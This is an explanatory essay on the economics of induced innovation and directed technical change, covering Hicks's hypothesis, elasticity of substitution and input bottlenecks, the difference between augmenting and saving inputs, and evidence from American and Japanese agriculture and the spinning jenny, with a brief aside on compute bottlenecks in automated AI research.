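# Induced innovation and directed technical change: does scarcity call forth inventions that save the scarce input?

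## What induced innovation is, and the economics it rests on

Induced innovation is the idea that when an input to production becomes more expensive relative to other inputs, inventors find methods that use less of it. An input, or factor of production, is anything used to make output, such as labour, capital, energy, raw materials or computing power. The idea goes back to a single sentence in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where the British economist John Hicks wrote that a change in relative input prices stimulates invention "directed to economising the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Daron Acemoglu, the economist most closely associated with directed technical change, writes in *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014) that Hicks was apparently the first to discuss the idea. Directed technical change is a later family of models in which profit-seeking inventors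 choose which input to improve.

Hicks's sentence makes two claims. Changes in input prices prompt inventions that would not otherwise have been made, and they direct inventors towards saving the input whose price has risen. Hicks was trying to explain why most inventions seemed to him to be labour-saving, by which he meant that they raised the marginal product of capital (the extra output from one more unit of it) by more than that of labour. The only capital-saving invention he could name with any confidence was wireless. He considered two other explanations. Labour-saving inventions might simply have attracted more notice because they caused more social friction, which he thought partly true but insufficient. The physical science of the previous two centuries might also have happened to favour machinery, which he thought improbable. He concluded that capital had grown faster than labour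 in Europe for several centuries, making labour relatively expensive, and that inventors had responded.

Hicks's argument depends on an assumption about "autonomous" inventions, those not prompted by prices. Lacking special knowledge, he supposed that they were divided evenly between saving labour and saving capital. If more of them save labour, they could explain the pattern that puzzled him without any effect from prices, and he admitted that science may favour one kind for quite long periods. He measured none of this, so his claim is a conjecture that fits a casual impression of industrial history. Economists have spent the decades since trying to work out when it would be true.

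### Two responses to a dear input

A firm whose fuel has become expensive can switch to another method that people in the trade already know, which economists call substitution. Or someone can invent a new method, which is innovation. Although the definitions are distinct, it is hard to tell from data which of the two has happened.

When a firm uses less of an input after its price rises, the firm's accounts alone can't show whether it switched to a known method or invented a new one. Suppose a bakery makes 1,000 loaves a day with 10 units of fuel and 10 hours of labour, and each unit or hour costs £1. The price of fuel then doubles. A year later, the bakery makes the same 1,000 loaves with 7 units of fuel and 14 hours of labour. This costs £28, while the old method would now cost £30. The baker may have adopted a slower way of tending the oven that every trade manual described but that had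 never been worth the extra hours, which would be substitution. Or the baker may have spent the year devising the method, which would be invention. Either could explain the whole change, so an economist would need other evidence to choose between them, such as patents, research spending or the date the method first appeared.

Hicks added a refinement that helps a little, by asking whether an induced invention would have saved money at the old prices, had anyone known of it. The method with 7 units of fuel and 14 hours would not have, since it would have cost £21 before the price rise, against £20 for the method then in use. An invention like that only makes it easier to adjust to the new prices, and the baker will drop it if fuel becomes cheap again. A method that needs 7 units of fuel and 12 hours would have cost £19 at the old prices, so the baker will keep it even if fuel falls back to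 £1 a unit. Hicks thought price changes sometimes prompt inventions of this second sort too. When labour is the expensive input, he regarded them as the only inventions that seriously threaten workers' real incomes. A baker who watched costs and knew of such a method would have used it all along, so if it first appears in the accounts after the price rise, it must be new. But the accounts can't show whether the price of fuel prompted it or whether it would have arrived that year anyway.

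Textbooks distinguish sharply between substitution and innovation, but the two are harder to separate in practice. An isoquant is a curve that joins all the combinations of inputs that yield the same output with known techniques. In the textbook account, substitution is a costless and immediate move along the curve, while innovation shifts the curve and requires research, which takes time and resources. *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion* (Thirtle and Ruttan 1986), a survey of the field, sets out this distinction and then explains that it is less clear in practice because knowledge of techniques costs money. A country where labour has been expensive for generations has little reason to keep detailed instructions for labour-intensive production, so a firm there would have to do development work before it could move far along the curve. The survey cites the economist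 Nathan Rosenberg, who held that today's possibilities for substitution are the product of past exploration.

How much change counts as innovation therefore depends on definitions. Salter, one of the economists in the survey, treated every design that existing scientific knowledge could support as already available, which leaves very little to attribute to innovation. Brozen, another, counted any change in a firm's methods as technological change, which leaves nothing to attribute to substitution. Hicks was partly responsible for the confusion. In 1932 he counted the search for new methods as a form of substitution, along with producing more of the goods that need little of the expensive input and adopting known methods that had not been profitable before. Much later, in a passage that Thirtle and Ruttan quote, he conceded that he had left it unclear whether induced inventions shift the production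 function or belong within an unchanged one.

By then Hicks had disowned the whole book. According to Flatau's *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, he called it a juvenile work and let it go out of print because he no longer wanted it to represent him. But other economists had immediately adopted a tool he introduced in the same chapter, and economists still need it to discuss scarce inputs.

### Elasticity and income shares

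The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. It is zero if the inputs must be used in a fixed ratio and infinite if they are interchangeable for practical purposes. In the bakery, doubling the relative price of fuel halved the ratio of fuel to labour, so σ is 1. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

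The dividing line is 1 because at that value a change in an input's price does not change its income share, which is the part of total cost or total income that goes to it. Fuel took half of the bakery's costs both before the price rise (£10 of £20) and after it (£14 of £28), because the higher price and lower use had offsetting effects on its share. When σ is below 1, firms cannot cut their use of the more expensive input enough to offset its higher price, so its share rises. When σ is above 1, its share falls.

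Hicks applied the rule to British history. He estimated that property received about 34 percent of home-produced income in 1880 and about 31 percent in 1913. Capital had probably grown faster than labour over that period, but its share had fallen, so he inferred that σ was somewhat below 1. That inference includes the effects of any inventions made in those 33 years. This was consistent with Hicks's view of invention as a form of substitution, but it means the inference can't show how much invention contributed.

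To go further one needs a formula for output. The usual choice is the CES production function, named for its constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K and L are the quantities of the two inputs, and α is the weight on K. If both inputs start at 1 and each earns its marginal product, α is also K's income share at the start. The exponent ρ expresses σ on a different scale. It is negative for gross complements, positive for gross substitutes, and zero when σ is 1, in which case the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α).

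### What a bottleneck is

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, and L grows while K stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 2/(1 + 1/L). Ten times as much L raises output to 1.82 times its starting level, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Whenever ρ is negative, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) without reaching it. The ceiling is 2 when σ = 0.5 and 32 when σ is five-sixths (about 0.83). At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and output grows as the square root of L.

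| Growth of the other input | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.83 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 2 | 32 | No ceiling |

A bottleneck is an input whose fixed supply limits output however much the other inputs grow. In a CES function with two inputs, this happens when σ is below 1. The limit can take a long time to matter: after a tenfold increase in L, an economy with an output ceiling of 32 is only slightly behind one with no ceiling. Meanwhile, the price of the fixed input, K, rises steeply relative to that of L. At σ = 0.5, by the time L has grown a hundredfold, K's relative price is 10,000 times its starting level and K takes 99 percent of all income. If Hicks was right that inventors respond to relative input prices, a bottleneck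 should give them a strong incentive to save the fixed input.

The ceiling on output also depends on the fixed input's initial share of costs. With a weight of α instead of one half, the ceiling is (1/α)^(σ/(1−σ)) times initial output. When σ is 0.5, output can grow to at most 20 times its initial level if the fixed input starts with 5 percent of costs, but only 2 times if it starts with half.

The value of σ therefore matters, but economists are unsure of it. For capital and labour, the pair they have studied most, Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, find that US estimates differ widely, both for the whole economy and for single industries. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019), in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, gathered 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. Correcting for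 publication bias, the use of aggregated data and a common omission in the estimating equations lowered it to 0.3. In the equal-weights example, a σ of 0.9 gives a ceiling of 512, and a σ of 0.3 gives a ceiling of about 1.35.

The bakery's problem arises here too. Thirtle and Ruttan describe a literature on the impossibility of estimating σ and the bias of technical change from the same data. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, dispute that. In simulations, where the true values are known, they could recover both under certain conditions, and they did best when they estimated the production function jointly with the equations for firms' choice of inputs. This is encouraging for the method, but those conditions may not hold in real data.

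Another reason not to take the bottom rows of the table literally is that nobody has tested the formula over a millionfold range. Economists often estimate σ in settings where the ratio of the two inputs varies only about twofold, as the research organisation Forethought points out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

The ceiling also assumes a given set of methods, but Hicks thought methods change. He argued that without invention, the best uses for a growing stock of capital run out and σ must eventually fall. Active invention can keep σ up, conceivably forever, but this gets harder as capital accumulates. Inventors might also augment the fixed input, which means making each unit do the work of more than one. This is not the same as saving the input. An improvement that makes one unit of K do the work of two doubles the ceiling but does not remove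 it.

### Where the views part

Economists who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about how inventors respond to scarcity. The first question is whether scarcity directs more invention toward saving the scarce input. Hicks thought it did, but a firm may welcome any reduction in cost, and an abundant input has more users to whom an inventor can sell. The second is whether scarcity changes the pace of invention. A shortage might prompt work that nobody would otherwise have done, or it might only move inventors from one project to another. The third is how much of the shortage invention makes up for. Inventors could respond as Hicks said and still leave most of the gap open. At σ = 0.5, doubling what each unit of K can do raises the ceiling on output only from 2 to 4, even if L has grown a hundredfold.

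People who study the automation of AI research ask these questions because the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than the supply of chips. AI research needs both cognitive labour, the thinking done by human or AI researchers, and research compute, the computing power used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ between these two inputs is below 1 and compute stays fixed, effective research effort has an upper bound. It therefore matters a great deal whether plentiful researchers would invent ways to manage with less compute.

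## Augmenting an input is not the same as saving it

An invention that doubles the work done by each litre of fuel may lead a firm to use either less or more fuel per hour of labour, depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between fuel and labour. Economists therefore use separate terms for an invention's effect on an input's productivity and its effect on demand for that input, and mixing them up often causes confusion.

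Input-augmenting technology has the same effect on production as having more of one input. If energy-augmenting technology, written A_E, rises from 1 to 2, a firm with 10 units of energy can produce what it previously could with 20. Biased technology raises the marginal product of one input relative to another's at given quantities of both. Input-saving technology is biased against an input, so firms want relatively less of it at given relative prices. Input-using technology is the opposite. An invention that raises labour's marginal product by 20 percent and energy's by 10 percent makes energy more productive, but it is energy-saving because it is biased towards labour.

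Economists test for bias in several ways. Hicks compared marginal products. Salter held input prices constant and checked whether the ratio of inputs changed, an approach Thirtle and Ruttan prefer for single firms and industries. If doubling all inputs doubles output, both tests give the same direction of bias, and its measured size differs only by a factor of σ. Most empirical researchers look at costs instead, and call technical change energy-saving when energy's share of costs falls for reasons other than a change in relative prices (Sorrell 2014, *Energy Substitution, Technical Change and Rebound Effects*).

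### Deriving the effect of an invention

Adding technology terms to the CES function for energy E and labour L gives

Y = [α(A_E E)^ρ + (1 − α)(A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Differentiating with respect to E gives energy's marginal product, α × A_E^ρ × E^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ). Labour's has the same form, with 1 − α, A_L and L in place of α, A_E and E. Output cancels when we divide one by the other. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and ρ − 1 is therefore −1/σ, the relative marginal product of energy is

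MP_E / MP_L = [α/(1 − α)] × (A_E/A_L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (E/L)^(−1/σ).

The last term captures scarcity. Its exponent is always negative, so energy's relative marginal product falls as energy becomes more plentiful. The exponent on technology is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1 and positive when σ is above 1. Acemoglu (2005), in *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, derives the same expression and warns against using A_E/A_L by itself as the measure of bias, which he says applied economists sometimes do "confusingly and incorrectly". The ratio shows whether technology has augmented energy or labor more, but a higher ratio can raise or lower the relative demand for energy.

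Doubling A_E makes each physical unit of energy supply two effective units, which by itself would double energy's relative marginal product. But it also makes effective energy twice as plentiful, which divides the relative value of each effective unit by 2^(1/σ). At σ = 0.5 the divisor is 4, so energy's relative marginal product halves. At σ = 1 the divisor is 2, and the two effects cancel. At σ = 2 the divisor is about 1.41, so energy's relative marginal product rises to about 1.41 times its old level.

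The table applies this doubling to the bakery's original 10 units of fuel and 10 hours of labour, with equal prices and equal weights.

| Effect of doubling A_E | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy's marginal product, same quantities | −11% | +41% | +71% |
| Labour's marginal product, same quantities | +78% | +41% | +21% |
| Energy's relative marginal product | 0.5 times | unchanged | 1.41 times |
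| Cheapest way to make 1,000 loaves at the old input prices | 6.0 fuel, 8.5 hours | 7.1 fuel, 7.1 hours | 8.9 fuel, 4.4 hours |
| Kind of invention | Energy-saving | Neutral | Energy-using |

At σ = 0.5, energy's marginal product falls only slightly, and most of the change in the ratio comes from the rise in labour's marginal product. Bias is defined by relative marginal products, so an input-saving invention can still raise the marginal product of the input it saves. Acemoglu later used the term "strongly labour-saving" for the stricter case in which labour's own marginal product falls.

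### Three pairs of inputs

Diesel and drivers' time are likely to be gross complements in a haulage firm. A lorry needs both, though the firm can substitute a little by driving more slowly, which saves fuel but takes more hours. If new engines double the distance a lorry covers per litre, a firm with the same diesel and drivers has more fuel than its drivers can put to good use. Another hour of driving becomes more valuable relative to another litre. At the old prices, the firm will buy less diesel per hour of driving, so the engine is energy-saving.

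In the earlier bakery arithmetic, σ between fuel and labour was 1. An oven that gets twice the heat from each unit of fuel also makes it cheaper to replace labour with heat. The baker uses 41 percent more heat, perhaps by running the oven hotter and tending it less, and cuts both fuel and labour hours by 29 percent. The ratio of fuel to labour does not change, and fuel still accounts for half of the costs.

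Electricity and labour are gross substitutes on a farm that can irrigate with either electric pumps or workers carrying buckets. If a new pump moves twice as much water per unit of electricity, the farm starts pumping water to plots that workers used to water by hand. With σ = 2 and unchanged input prices, the farm doubles its electricity use per hour of labour. The pump augments energy, as the new engine does, but it is energy-using.

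Economists rely partly on assumption to decide which of these resembles a whole economy. Sorrell lists nine models economists use to study energy and climate policy. Several modellers set σ between energy and other inputs at 0.4 or 0.5, two set it at 1 throughout, and none goes above 1. The same energy-augmenting invention is therefore energy-saving in most of these models and neutral in others. Sorrell finds only a weak connection between the assumed values and the empirical literature, which is itself inconclusive. He cites a review by Raj and Veall of studies that reused a single dataset on US manufacturing. Those studies produced 38 estimates of a related measure of substitution between energy and capital, ranging from −3.94 to +10.84. Because the estimates are so far apart, I would not put much weight on a claim that an invention is energy-saving unless it comes with a defence of its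 value of σ.

### Using less per unit of output

In everyday speech, saving energy often means lowering energy use per unit of output, a ratio economists call energy intensity. According to the US Energy Information Administration's page *Energy Efficiency Definition*, most of what people define as energy efficiency is really energy intensity. *A Child's Guide to Energy Intensity and Energy Efficiency* (Figus and Swales, 2022) distinguishes energy intensity from energy-augmenting technical change, which it calls energy effectiveness.

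Energy intensity is a poor guide to an invention's bias. In the table, fuel per loaf falls at all three values of σ, even when the invention is energy-using. It can also fall without any invention, if fuel becomes more expensive and the baker uses more labour instead. A whole country's energy intensity can fall because heavy industry has shrunk.

An energy-augmenting invention can even raise energy use per unit of output. The bakery results hold the prices of fuel and labour fixed. Sorrell gives a formula for when the price of energy is fixed relative to the price of output, but the value of labour and capital can rise. Each one percent improvement in energy-augmenting technology then changes output per unit of energy by (1 − σ) percent. If σ is 2 and energy starts with 5 percent of costs, doubling A_E halves output per unit of energy and raises energy's share to 10 percent. As the other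 inputs become more expensive, firms shift further towards energy.

Using less fuel per loaf does not necessarily reduce total fuel use. At σ = 0.5, the new oven cuts the fuel needed for 1,000 loaves from 10 units to 6. But if cheaper bread doubled sales, the bakery would burn 12 units. This is an example of the rebound effect.

### Hicks-neutral and Harrod-neutral change

Technical change is Hicks-neutral if it leaves the ratio of marginal products unchanged at given quantities of the inputs. An invention that augments every input in the same proportion is Hicks-neutral because A_E/A_L stays the same. It multiplies the whole production function by a number. If that number were 2, the bakery would need 5 units of fuel and 5 hours of labor to make its 1,000 loaves.

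Harrod-neutral change, named after the economist Roy Harrod, leaves the marginal product of capital unchanged when the capital-output ratio is constant. Purely labour-augmenting change does this. Growth theorists favour it because they want models in which output and capital can grow at the same steady rate indefinitely. Acemoglu notes in his lecture slides *Directed Technological Change* (2014) that such balanced growth is possible only if technical change eventually becomes purely labour-augmenting.

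Harrod-neutral change is usually not neutral in Hicks's sense. With capital in place of energy in the formula, doubling A_L lowers labour's relative marginal product if σ is below 1 and raises it if σ is above 1. The fall is 7 percent if σ is 0.9, the average of published estimates that Gechert and colleagues collected, and 80 percent if σ is 0.3, their corrected value.

These figures hold capital and labour fixed, but in a balanced-growth model capital accumulates as technology improves. If A_L and the capital stock both double, labour's marginal product doubles relative to capital's, whatever the value of σ. Wages can therefore keep rising even if every invention is labour-saving by Hicks's definition.

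### False disagreements

If σ between labour and capital is 2, an invention can be both labour-augmenting and capital-saving. Two economists who each use one of these terms will seem to disagree if either treats "augmenting" and "saving" as synonyms, as careful writers have done. Thirtle and Ruttan describe one kind of technical change as "purely labour-saving or augmenting". In their diagram, firms use less labour and the same amount of capital for a given output at constant input prices. Labour-augmenting change has that effect only if σ is zero. At σ = 0.5, as with fuel in the bakery, firms also use less of the other input, and above 1 the change is not labour-saving at all. *Factor-Augmenting Technical Change* estimates how fast technology augments each input, but summarises the result as technical change that is "more energy-saving than capital- and labour-saving", which is a safe description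 only if σ is below 1.

The confusion can also affect conclusions about policy. Sorrell describes a widely cited study in which Hogan and Jorgenson found that technical change in US industry was energy-using between 1958 and 1979. Saunders argued that this result suggested efficiency improvements had increased total energy use. Sorrell points out that energy's cost share also responds to technology that augments capital, labour and materials. Suppose σ is 0.5, energy-augmenting technology improves by half and labour-augmenting technology doubles. A_E/A_L falls to 0.75, so energy's relative marginal product rises by a third. Technical change is energy-using here because labour-augmenting technology improved faster, so a finding of energy-using change is weak evidence of how better energy technology affected energy use.

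In 2005 Acemoglu wrote that Hicks's sentence about invention is never correct as a claim about bias, though it would be true of augmentation when σ is below 1. *Localized and Biased Technologies* explains more fully that "economising" on an input could mean inventing technology biased against it or technology that augments it. Acemoglu's models predict that when an input becomes scarcer, technology becomes biased against it, and he concludes that this contradicts Hicks on the first reading.

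It looks to me like support for Hicks. The labour-saving inventions he expected expensive labour to prompt are, by his own definition, biased against labour. The apparent conflict arises because Acemoglu reverses the first reading, restating it as a prediction that technology will become biased in favour of the scarce input. He makes another slip soon afterwards by writing that scarcity encourages inventors to augment the scarce input if σ is above 1. His derivation gives that result for σ below 1, as he says correctly on the following page.

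As long as the scarcer input is also the more expensive one, Hicks and Acemoglu predict the same direction of bias. The kind of invention that produces this bias depends on σ. Inventors economise on scarce labour by augmenting labour if σ is below 1, and by augmenting whatever can replace labour if σ is above 1.

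## The view that scarcity steers invention

Hicks did not explain how a rise in an input's price would change what inventors work on. Syed Ahmad, an economist then at the University of Khartoum, worked out a mechanism in the 1960s. The *Economic Journal* rejected the first version of his paper, and Charles Kennedy, who had refereed it, published a rival model in 1964, two years before Ahmad's appeared. The agricultural economists Hayami and Ruttan (1993) recount this in *Induced Technical and Institutional Change Evaluation and Reassessment*. They had used Ahmad's model in their own research on farming, which became the best-known evidence for Hicks's claim.

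### Choosing which invention to pay for

In Ahmad's model, a firm has a fixed amount of skill and time to spend on research, which it could use to develop any one of several techniques, each with its own isoquant. Ahmad used the term "innovation possibility curve" for the curve that just touches all these isoquants from below. The firm develops whichever technique on the curve costs least at current prices.

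Suppose the baker can afford to develop one of three ovens. Once built, each oven needs fixed amounts of fuel and labour to bake 1,000 loaves.

| Oven | Fuel | Hours of labour | Cost with fuel at £1 | Cost with fuel at £2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 | £17 | £22 |
| B | 8 | 8 | £16 | £24 |
| C | 12 | 5 | £17 | £29 |

An hour of labour costs £1 throughout. When fuel also costs £1, the baker develops oven B. When fuel costs £2, the baker develops oven A, which saves £2 per 1,000 loaves compared with B. The baker is trying to lower the total bill, not to save fuel in particular. The baker also doesn't need to expect the price of fuel to rise further, an expectation that was essential to an earlier theory by the economist William Fellner.

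A baker who has installed oven B can do little at first if the price of fuel doubles. Later, another round of research becomes possible, and by then general progress will have improved all the available ovens. Ahmad assumed that it would improve them evenly, in which case the baker's next oven will save fuel.

He also warned that progress might be uneven. If science greatly improved ovens like A while C stayed as it was, the baker would develop a fuel-saving oven even if fuel were cheap, and an observer might wrongly attribute the oven to the price of fuel. This is the same problem as Hicks's autonomous inventions. Ahmad's model also assumes a fixed budget, so it can explain the direction of invention but not its pace.

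Hans Binswanger relaxed the assumption that the research budget is fixed. He treated research as a series of draws from a distribution of possible improvements, much as a plant breeder tests one seed line after another. As Thirtle and Ruttan summarise his model, a firm directs research towards saving an input when it expects to spend a lot on that input in total over the coming years. A bakery with a wage bill ten times its fuel bill may therefore still put most of its research into saving labour after the price of fuel doubles. Firms also do less of a given kind of research when it is expensive or unproductive, and more research of every kind when their output is worth more.

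### American machines and Japanese rice

Hayami and Ruttan (1971), in *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development*, compared the United States, where farmers had plenty of land but few workers, with Japan, where they had many workers and very little land. From 1880 to 1960, farm output grew at almost the same rate in both countries, about 1.5 percent a year, but they achieved this growth in different ways.

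| | US, 1880 | US, 1960 | Japan, 1880 | Japan, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arable land per male worker (hectares) | 10 | 46 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Horsepower per male worker | 1.8 | 40.9 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Fertilizer per hectare (kg) | 1.5 | 41.6 | 13 | 260 |
| Output per male worker (1880 = 100) | 100 | 680 | 100 | 453 |
| Output per hectare (1880 = 100) | 100 | 143 | 100 | 280 |

In the United States, machines such as the reaper and later the combine harvester let each worker farm more land. In Japan, breeders developed rice that made good use of fertilizer. Traditional varieties gain little from heavy doses, so cheap fertilizer would not have raised yields much without new seed. Hayami and Ruttan saw a similar pattern in Southeast Asia, where fertilizer in the early 1960s was cheaper relative to rice than it had been in Japan at the start of the century, yet yields had barely risen since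 the mid-1950s. They attributed this to the time it takes to breed new varieties and the lack of institutions to do it. Responsive varieties arrived in the late 1960s. The delay fits their account of fertilizer and seed, but it also means that there was very little invention for years despite a favourable price.

Their statistical test related input ratios to price ratios, using observations five years apart. For the United States, relative prices accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in land and power per worker. The price of fertilizer relative to land accounted by itself for almost 90 percent of the variation in fertilizer per hectare. When they plotted the American and Japanese fertilizer figures together, the relationship with that price was essentially the same in both countries. The Japanese results for land and power per worker were much weaker. They suggested this was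 because these ratios had varied too little in Japan, and because farmers there had often wanted machinery for other reasons. Horse ploughing, for example, caught on because deeper cultivation raised yields.

All these figures describe the use of inputs, which the bakery example showed is not enough to identify invention. Hayami and Ruttan assumed that farmers with a fixed set of techniques have little room to substitute one input for another, and argued that a 23-fold rise in horsepower per worker must therefore have involved new techniques. That is reasonable for changes of this size, but it doesn't show that prices prompted the techniques. Two series that both trend in one direction for eighty years will correlate closely whether or not one causes the other. In 1993 Hayami and Ruttan described their early method as "more of a plausibility test".

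They also had to explain why prices would matter to public research stations, which did much of the inventing in agriculture and did not seek profits. They argued that when an input's price rises, farmers look for ways to use less of it and press the stations to develop them. They expected this to work best where farmers had strong associations and research was decentralised. In the United States, each state's experiment station saw part of its job as keeping its own farmers competitive with those of other states. The scientists could be indifferent to prices, as long as they earned money or prestige by solving problems that farmers cared about.

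Ruttan had seen a similar case at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. In 1964 a Japanese plant physiologist and an American agronomist there reported quite different responses to fertilizer from the same experiment. Ruttan and an engineer suspected that weeding explained the difference. The Japanese scientist, used to cheap labour, had weeded intensively, while the American had waited for the weeds to spread and then sprayed herbicide, which killed some of the rice. Hayami and Ruttan use the story to show how deeply the scarcities of a scientist's home country can shape research. But both scientists were working in the Philippines, so the story is also evidence that scientists can keep responding to conditions in their home countries after they leave.

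Other economists thought farmers' influence on research was less benign. Alain de Janvry argued that large landowners can steer public research towards saving the inputs that are scarce for them, which may be plentiful for everyone else. Hayami and Ruttan largely accepted this argument. It is compatible with induced innovation, but it implies that research can respond to the prices large landowners face, and an input's national average price is a poor guide to those.

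### Separating invention from substitution

Binswanger first heard the American and Japanese results as a student, when Ruttan presented them at a seminar. He objected in a term paper that the results could not distinguish substitution from invention, and he tried to do better in his doctoral thesis.

Binswanger started from cost shares. He used an estimate of how easily farmers can substitute between inputs to calculate how much a change in prices would have altered each input's share of costs with known techniques. He attributed the rest of the change to technology. In the bakery, fuel made up half of costs both before and after its price doubled. If σ between fuel and labour is 0.5, the price rise alone would have lifted fuel's share to 59 percent, so technical change must have been fuel-saving. If σ is 1, the price rise alone would have left fuel's share at half, so the same accounts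 show no bias.

Binswanger found that technical change in the United States was fertilizer-using and machinery-using from 1912 to 1968, and labour-saving from 1948. Thirtle and Ruttan report that the trends and turning points were consistent with input prices. Machinery looked like an exception, because its relative price had risen, until Hayami and Ruttan adjusted machinery prices for improvements in quality.

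Binswanger's test was a real advance on the earlier one, but it still depends on estimates of substitution, which he took from the years 1949 to 1964 and applied to more than half a century. The agricultural economists Yoav Kislev and Willis Peterson claimed that relative prices alone, without any technical change, could explain the growth in the size of American farms and in land per worker. Hayami and Ruttan responded with estimates in which substitution and invention both mattered.

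Conflicting findings about Japan have both been read as support for Hicks. Binswanger found that technical change there was labour-using until 1928, which Thirtle and Ruttan count as some support. Nghiep applied a slightly modified version of Binswanger's method to the years 1905 to 1939 and found that technical change was strongly labour-saving. Nghiep also claimed support for Hicks, because wages had risen faster than other input prices. If both findings count in favour of the hypothesis, Japanese data can't do much to test it.

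### Disputes over the farm evidence

Hayami and Ruttan's colleagues extended the original test to Britain, France, Germany and Denmark. The hypothesis held up well for fertilizer but not for land and labour. In most cases the amount of land per worker did not respond to the relative price of land and labour as predicted. Thirtle ran the test separately for American crops and got the wrong sign on that price in all eight equations. Japan, Britain, France and Denmark all had periods of labour-saving technical change while wages were falling relative to land prices.

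Ruttan and colleagues attributed the anomaly either to an innate labour-saving bias in what technology made possible or to European farmers' adoption of machines designed for American conditions. Either explanation could be right. But Hicks had hoped to do without an innate bias, and if one might exist, labour-saving inventions in a high-wage country are no longer good evidence that wages prompted them.

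The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (1993) then challenged the American case in *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture*. They assembled new state and regional data from 1880 to 1980 and found no support for the hypothesis. Regional data provide a useful check because a national average can combine places with very different prices and crops. If prices steered invention, the pattern should also appear within the country.

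Olmstead and Rhode, in *Creating Abundance*, also challenged the idea that American farming mechanised first and turned to biological innovation only later. Hayami and Ruttan had dated that turn to the 1930s, when fertilizer became much cheaper, but Olmstead and Rhode found new crop varieties transforming American agriculture well before then. Hayami and Ruttan's figures show American output per hectare falling by 28 percent between 1880 and 1920, which looks like an absence of biological progress. But average yields can fall even as seed improves if farmers are moving onto poorer land, where better seed may make a crop possible. The early spread of new varieties still fits poorly with a theory that predicts little breeding where land is cheap.

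The economist McCloskey, in *An Open Letter to Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode*, wrote that their work "blows sky high" the whole idea of induced innovation, which had never made economic sense to her because "a dollar saved is a dollar saved". That goes too far. Salter had made the same point about costs decades earlier, and the baker in Ahmad's model also considers only total cost. The American evidence weakens Hayami and Ruttan's account of the United States but doesn't affect the logic of Ahmad's model.

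Later statistical tests have not settled the matter. *Induced Innovation in United States Agriculture, 1880–1990* (Thirtle, Schimmelpfennig and Townsend, 2002) used a model that separates substitution from technical change. It found that changes in relative prices and research spending came before changes in the bias of technical change and helped to predict them, and it concluded that prices were one influence among several. Several other studies since the 1990s, with better data and methods than the early ones, have found more evidence against the hypothesis.

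Induced innovation may fail these tests partly because nearly all of them cover only the demand for inventions. They relate input prices to what farmers do and assume that research to save one input costs about as much as research to save another. Binswanger's model gives no reason to expect that. If labour becomes expensive but labour-saving research is expensive too, inventors may reasonably work on something else. Cowan, Lee and Shumway (2014) therefore included data on American public spending on research to save particular inputs. They found more support for induced innovation than recent studies of the same industry that had used input prices alone. This is only one study, but it suggests that some of the failures reflect an incomplete test.

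The link between cheap fertilizer and seed that can use it has held up best. It appears in several countries, and a farmer can't get the full benefit of the fertilizer without the seed. The claim that expensive labour explains American farm machinery is much less certain.

### Expensive labour in industry

That claim has a longer history in manufacturing. Ruttan traced some of his interest to a 1963 lecture by the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk, whose *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* had appeared the year before. Habakkuk developed an argument by Erwin Rothbarth. Rothbarth held that abundant land made American farming lucrative, so factories had to pay high wages to attract workers and therefore installed more labour-saving equipment than British factories did.

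Peter Temin pointed out that neither author had distinguished clearly between more machinery per worker and better machinery, although only the second requires invention. American factories might also have been quicker to adopt machines that both countries knew about. If American industry grew faster, or scrapped its machines sooner, its equipment would have been newer on average whatever wages were. Edward Ames and Nathan Rosenberg thought American techniques depended on cheap natural resources, which would make them resource-using as much as labour-saving. These objections, which Thirtle and Ruttan set out, don't refute Habakkuk, but they mean his evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

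Allen (2007) argues in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* that the spinning jenny was worth more in England than in France because it replaced labour with capital. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the jenny in the 1760s. It ran many spindles from one wheel, so one woman could spin several threads at once. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, whereas a spinning wheel seldom cost more than one shilling. By the eighteenth century, English wages were up to two and a half times as high as French wages relative to the cost of capital.

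Allen calculated the return to a woman who bought a spinning jenny for use at home. In his central case, she had spun for the equivalent of 100 full days a year, and the jenny tripled her output per hour. She could produce the same yarn in 33 days and save 67. At an English spinner's wage of 6¼ pence a day, that was worth 417 pence a year. Maintenance cost 84 pence a year, which left 333 pence. The jenny cost 840 pence and lasted ten years, so the return was 38 percent. In France, the machine was so expensive relative to wages that the return was only 2.5 percent. For India he got −5.2 percent, but he had no Indian jenny prices and had to infer the cost from general price differences, so that figure is closer to a conjecture.

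Other investments at the time paid about 15 percent. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories, although the government had obtained a jenny from Lancashire in 1771 and promoted it. Allen inferred that the incentive to invent followed the incentive to adopt. He thought developing the jenny took several years and no more than about £500, but even that would have been wasted in a country where nobody wanted to use it.

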